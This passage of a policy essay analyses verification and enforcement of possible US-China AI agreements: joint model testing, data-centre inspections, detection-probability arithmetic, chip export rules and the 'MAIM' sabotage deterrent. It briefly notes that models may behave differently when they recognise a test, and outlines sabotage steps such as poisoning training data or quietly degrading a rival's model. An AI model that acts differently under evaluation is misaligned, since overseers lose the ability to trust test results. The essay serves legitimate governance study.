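- Before release, developers would test a model for its most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people.
- Third parties would run tests that others could repeat.
- After release, AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.
- Cryptography would let outsiders check claims without seeing the model's weights or data.
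- Scientists from China, America, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere would design the checks together.

Dong objects to American standards for judging these tests. She argues that American institutions wrote the standards for American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" are now also used to protect companies and justify export controls. Her example is Anthropic's Mythos, which some institutions could use fully while others had restricted access or none. In her view, access depended more on an institution's geopolitical camp than on its safety record.

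Her objection is reasonable when applied to thresholds. If a treaty banned models that scored above a level Americans had chosen, Chinese companies would be letting their competitors decide which Chinese models were legal. Her objection is weaker for abilities that anyone can observe, such as breaking into a test network, because a break-in is evident no matter who built the network.

Joint tests would also involve a trade-off between transparency and security. To design a good hacking test together, each government would have to reveal some of the attacks it knew about. Developers who saw the questions in advance could also train their models to pass. Each government might therefore write half the tests and keep them secret until the day of testing.

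Dong accepts that a safety pledge without outside checks offers Washington little reassurance, that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that checks must be as adversarial as those in arms control. But her essay concentrates on models that developers have declared, and she doesn't propose counting chips or searching for hidden data centres. Her methods could catch a company that lied about a model's abilities but would do little to catch a government that kept a model secret. She is also more confident in cryptography than the technology justifies, at least for proving how a developer trained a large model.

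Dong doesn't speak for the government. In *Beyond Accusation* (2026), she describes herself as a long-time observer of US-China talks on AI, and China Daily, a state newspaper, has published her work. Her essay therefore shows that a scholar at a leading university can publicly argue for outside checks. Xue Lan has more obvious influence. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* lists him as chair of China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, and he took part in a discussion on Capitol Hill in May 2026. Chinese scholars have already lobbied successfully for an AI safety association, but giving foreigners access to data centres would be a much larger decision.

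Official statements have been less specific. When foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the AI dialogue in September, he spoke of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Yeni Şafak, and didn't mention inspection. The account linked to the state broadcaster came closer to discussing inspection when it demanded identical audit rules, but its demand was aimed at American companies. The best guide to Beijing's attitude may be the nuclear test-ban talks of the 1990s. Chinese diplomats accepted on-site inspections in principle, but tried to make them harder to trigger and to keep other countries' intelligence out of the decision to inspect. China would probably take a similar position on AI.

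### Whether Washington would admit Chinese inspectors

The United States has acted similarly. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into domestic law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that American drug companies also lobbied against a verification protocol for the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to lose, since anyone who copies a model's weights has the complete product.

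Washington would probably object more strongly to inspectors sent by Beijing than it did to engineers in China working on Pentagon computer systems. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers there, under American supervision, to help maintain the systems. Microsoft ended the practice within days, and the defence secretary said that Chinese engineers would have no part in the work.

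American companies have shown more interest in outside checks by people they trust. Amodei has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory, with the same access as an employee. No American law requires this, and his company doesn't even sell its models to Chinese-owned firms. Trump's opposition to international AI rules makes a treaty with foreign inspectors still less likely while he is president.

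China needs inspectors somewhat less than the United States does. American developers apply for planning permission, negotiate for electricity before public regulators and describe their largest sites to investors, so a Chinese analyst can estimate much of America's computing power from public information. Coe and Vaynman found that this kind of openness made American officials feel at a disadvantage during the Cold War, which is why they pushed for inspections and Moscow resisted. But public records don't show what the chips are used for, or how many the intelligence agencies have. Without inspections, each government would have to trust what the other said about both.

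A more realistic start would be an international team of inspectors from which each government could exclude the other's nationals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests trial audits of data centres, limited to the largest clusters and designed to protect trade secrets, though it describes an inspection agency made up of American allies as more likely than one that includes China. A US-China trial could cover one commercial site in each country, with no military customers, and inspectors could be limited to counting chips. Each government would presumably choose the site least likely to reveal a violation, so the trial would prove almost nothing about compliance. But it would require both governments to change their secrecy rules, persuade a company to cooperate and admit foreign inspectors, and neither has yet done that for an AI data centre.

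## What would make both sides keep an agreement

Admitting inspectors to one data centre would prove that Beijing and Washington can grant access, but not that either would keep obeying a limit once it harmed their interests. No court could force them to, so an AI agreement between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government prefers keeping it to cheating, given the chance of getting caught. Each would also have to prefer keeping it to leaving openly. Chinese officials have more reason to fear that Washington would leave openly than that it would cheat.

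### The chance of getting caught

Compared with complying, a government that cheats gains G if it goes undetected and loses L if others find out. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. The government does better by complying when that sum is negative, which happens when p is above G/(G + L).

For a small violation with G at 10 and L at 40, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter it, as in the earlier example of secret cheating. If cheating could win a decisive lead, G might be 100, and the threshold would rise to about 71%. Monitors with a 30% chance of catching a cheat in any one year have about a 66% chance over three years, which would deter the small violation but not the bid for a decisive lead. L would have to rise tenfold, from 40 to 400, for penalties alone to bring the second threshold down to 20%.

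The three-year figure also assumes that cheating takes three years. A large training run takes about three months, and the same monitors would have less than a 9% chance of catching it in that time, which is too low to deter even the small violation. Speed of detection therefore matters as much as thoroughness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building compliance checks into chips, argues that if verification worked almost in real time, a side that cheated might have only hours to turn its head start into a decisive advantage.

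### False alarms and suspicion

This calculation assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent government, but American officials wrongly accused the *Yinhe*. Suppose a compliant government has a 5% chance each year of being wrongly accused, or about 14% over three years, and suffers the same loss of 40 if it is. Compliance is then worth less, so the threshold for the small violation rises from 20% to 31%.

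Suspicion of the other side does more damage. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that its rival is secretly cheating, and expects to lose 100 if the rival overtakes it, a loss it could avoid by having its own secret programme. The threshold for the small violation then rises from 20% to 60%. A government with little interest in cheating might cheat as insurance, as Soviet germ-weapons scientists thought they were doing. Monitoring therefore has to reassure honest governments as well as catch dishonest ones, which requires evidence that both sides believe.

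The loss L also depends on somebody imposing the penalty. A government that expects its rivals to argue about the evidence for two years will treat a threatened penalty of 40 as much smaller.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

The time available to detect cheating can shrink even if neither side's AI improves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. One country starts six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed development on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months, because it would have more computing power.

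Gan values mutual restraint at 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. In the formula above, G is therefore 0.7 and L is 1.5, so monitors need about a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. As the time available to catch one shrinks, the two countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep that chance at 32%, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the pause to about 32 months. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the pause could last only 11 months.

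Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the information it reveals to a rival, which worried Coe and Vaynman more. And a 32% chance of detection deters only governments that weigh the risk. One reckless enough to cheat anyway would succeed about two times in three. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it is a good reason to limit how many chips each side accumulates during a pause, as well as what it does with them.

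Making the agreement more valuable also helps it last. When Gan added a verified promise that both countries would do equal safety research, the pause in the example lasted about 25 months instead of 19, because cooperation was safer and each side had more to lose by ending it.

### How the four kinds of agreement compare

| Agreement | Gain from secretly breaking it | Chance that others notice | Would both sides keep it? |
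|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Small | High if the incident damages the other country's networks, low if it stays at home | Probably, for incidents that cross the border |
| Human control of weapons | Small for nuclear launch, large for drones in a war | Very low | Only where neither army wants to break it |
| Shared testing and red lines | Small for comparing methods, larger for a forbidden ability | High for published models, low for secret ones | Perhaps, for released models |
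| Limits on training runs | Possibly decisive | Fairly high at 10²⁶ FLOP, low at 10²⁴ | Only with fast monitoring and heavy penalties |

These judgements are based on the evidence in earlier sections. Both sides would probably keep a commitment to notify each other because they would gain little by staying silent. The damaged country would usually notice anyway, and a late admission would look worse than an early one.

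The promise on military decisions requires less of either government than a limit on training runs, but both would find it hard to keep. Competition for speed on the battlefield would affect it, although Bessent told CNBC that competition for AI supremacy would not, according to The Straits Times. A commander who suspected that the other side's drones no longer waited for approval would want the same for his own, and nobody could show him that his suspicion was wrong.

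### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, would go no further than the first row of the table. In *Talk, But Don't Sign Anything*, published in May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, it supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and discussion of military AI, and compares them to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. But it opposes enforceable limits because, when cheating is hard to detect, they restrain only the government that obeys them. It cites the naval and biological weapons treaties as warnings.

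In effect, R Street thinks that the gain from cheating on AI limits is large and the chance of detection close to zero. It writes that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and that a compliant research programme looks just like one that breaks the rules. This is true of research on paper and small training runs, but much less true of the largest runs, which need huge clusters. For those runs, compute could serve as a rough equivalent of tonnage.

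A defender of R Street's position could answer that tonnage remained a useful measure, while better algorithms will steadily weaken any compute limit. This is a strong objection to a permanent limit, but a weak one if the limit expires after five years unless both governments renew it.

Talks that set no limits may also make later limits easier to keep. Chris McGuire expects little from the relationship but thought dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, according to VOA. If talks lowered the suspicion in the example above from 20% to 10%, the required chance of detection would fall from 60% to 40%. R Street wants engineers and scientists to take part in the talks and thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI. Finance officials are also unlikely to learn much about whether the other side's laboratories are cheating.

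### Mutual limits from self-interest

Advocates of mutual limits reply that fear of losing control can change the incentives themselves. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out the argument in the Belgian-American race model mentioned earlier, which has not had peer review. Each of two countries either pauses or races towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe hurts both countries, whoever causes it. How each behaves depends on how bad its leaders think the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely:

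- If they think it would be bad enough, pausing is best whatever the rival does.
- At a middling level, each country would rather pause, but only if it is confident that the other will too.
- If they care less about it than about the rival winning, both race.

In the middle case, verification could lead both governments to pause instead of race, without changing what either wants. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, because a government is less willing to take risks for something that may be impossible to build.

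The model's weak point is that it assumes the leaders are afraid without showing that they are. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, and cite open letters by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These are poor evidence of what the Politburo fears. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) raises another objection, that armies want abilities a pause would forbid, such as hacking. It adds that without verification, each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on. Verifying very large training runs now looks feasible, which answers part of the objection, but armies will still want those abilities.

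Fear of a race might make leaders more willing to sign a limit, but it could also make the limit harder to enforce. In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. When Gan assumed much higher risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leading country preferred to keep pausing even after catching a cheat. No amount of monitoring could deter cheating, because the threat to restart wasn't believable until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous. Leaders who are terrified of a race could have the same problem unless they had some other penalty for cheating.

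### Securing a lead first

Another group wants to use chip controls to widen America's lead and then negotiate from a stronger position. Aschenbrenner proposed a version of this in 2024, and Amodei proposed another in September 2026. A larger lead should make cheating less tempting for China, because a secret attempt to overtake the US would be less likely to succeed. It should also give Washington more time to respond to any cheating, and chips to offer in exchange for restraint.

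Gan's model supports the direction of this argument, but the gain in time may be modest. With the growth of its research capacity halved, to represent hardware restrictions, the follower took 13.3 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reached the follower raised the time to 14.9 months. On those numbers, American laboratories could gain more time by guarding their methods than Washington could by withholding chips, and Beijing would have less to complain about. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets about four fifths of its early progress from the leader's ideas. Gan inferred that share from assumed catch-up times and did not measure it.

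If the United States waits to negotiate until its lead in AI is secure, Beijing has to believe that it will still want an agreement when it has the least need for one. Chinese officials who remember the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal would probably doubt that, and they would have an incentive to try to catch up before the lead became unbeatable. Supporters of waiting can reply that the United States would still fear losing control of its own AI and would still need China's restraint. They could be more convincing if they said in advance how large a lead would be enough and what they would then offer China.

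### The chip rule of November 2026

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that chips rented in data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days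 to get a licence. Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil also need a licence, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

With 750 H100s, a developer could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and would need about a year to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US has in effect set a low limit on rented compute that applies only to its rivals.

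The next day, Beijing's commerce ministry said that the rule ran counter to the two leaders' understandings and that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China could retaliate strongly by restricting critical minerals. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting these minerals. The truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, while a separate suspension covering gallium, germanium and antimony lasts until November 2027.

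Xi still met Trump two days after the ministry's statement, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. Beijing reacted more strongly in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. So the new rule irritated Beijing but did not end contact between the leaders, though it may be one reason no AI exchange was published in November.

### Whether chips can buy restraint

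The chips are worth something to China. Its leading laboratories still rely on Nvidia for the intensive early stage of training, and China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Washington could also trade access to them because, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), officials will review licence applications case by case.

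But no one appears to have offered Beijing chips in return for limits on AI. Washington has been holding back on chip controls in exchange for minerals, and it cannot easily trade the same concession twice. Its chip policy has also both loosened and tightened within a year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased the review of some chip exports to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November it tightened the rules on rentals. That same week Trump told Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that waiting might work as well as making concessions.

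He might also conclude that China's behaviour hardly matters. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the scholar Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic political pressure and struggles between departments. Chen was dismissing an American policy in a Chinese state newspaper, but he had some grounds. The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal linked to an alleged Chinese spy, and the Commerce Department said it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent runs both the Treasury and the AI talks, so he could link the chip rule to the talks if he wanted to.

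Suppose access to chips were worth 30 to China, and China would lose it if monitors caught a violation. L would rise from 40 to 70, and the detection threshold for deterring a bid for a decisive lead would fall from 71% to 59%. The 66% chance of detection over three years would then be enough to deter one. But if Washington withheld the chips regardless of what China did, China would have no access to lose, and the threshold would stay at 71%.

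Rented compute would suit this bargain better than exported chips, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer within minutes, while a chip already in China is hard to recall. Washington could license a large data centre in Malaysia for Chinese developers on condition that inspectors saw how they used it. Data centres already have to find out who owns their customers to comply with the new rule. Beijing would dislike depending on compute that Washington could cut off, and American hawks would object that any extra compute helps China catch up. Both objections are fair, but unlike the present rule, the arrangement would give each government something to lose.

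### Threatened sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think that a heavy penalty already exists. They argue that if one great power came close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would wreck the project before that happened. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

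The threatened attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then spoil the training data or quietly degrade the model. If that failed, open cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. The last steps would be missiles and threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government could not protect itself by building underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the project. Since every government knows this, none should try for dominance, and governments can reach that standoff without lengthy treaty negotiations.

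*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war. If laboratories became good at resisting hackers, missiles would be the only threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary, and want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means and to build large data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but they assume that leaders would interpret an attack correctly in a crisis.

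Quiet sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a developer who blames a software fault for a failed run has no reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which gives attackers cover. But a developer who starts blaming China for every fault may retaliate for an accident. If both governments practised sabotage, the incident channel would be much harder to run, because neither could honestly say that it had no agents in the other's data centres.

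The threat of sabotage doesn't remove the need for inspections either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to use the threat to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only serving customers. With inspections, the strategy starts to look like an agreement enforced by the threat of attack. It may describe what the two governments would do if everything else failed, but it would be a bad reason to stop negotiating.

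### What happens if China catches up

Whether China gains more from limits when it is behind than when it is ahead depends on the type of limit. A high common ceiling would bind American developers first, while a freeze on both sides' abilities would keep China in second place. Under a freeze, China's weaker position makes an agreement harder to keep. When Gan raised the leader's share of control from 50% to 60%, the pause lasted about three months instead of 19, because the follower had less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from breaking out.

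If the gap closed, the terms would look fairer, but each side would have less warning. In Gan's example, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind in ability, could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could not start at the original price. Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most likely when the sides are nearly even, because cutting a few corners could decide who wins.

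As China caught up, it would have less interest in a common ceiling, and America would presumably have more. The chips Washington could offer would also lose value if Chinese ones became good enough. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 turns out well, Beijing will have less reason to accept inspections in exchange for American chips.

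These pressures favour bargaining while China is far enough behind to leave some warning time but still wants foreign compute, which describes the end of 2026 fairly well. But China is also close enough to hope to catch up without a bargain, and the American president rejects anything that would control the technology. Neither government has necessarily noticed that the incentives favour bargaining.

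The terms could still allow for a change of leader. Washington could release compute in stages as Chinese sites opened to inspectors, so that if either government walked out, the other would have given up only one stage. Iran had no such protection under the nuclear deal, because it had already shipped out its uranium when the United States left. The agreement could also set the same limit for both countries and require them to review it every year. A government that had moved ahead could then argue openly for a higher limit, and its rival would have some warning before the old limit ended.
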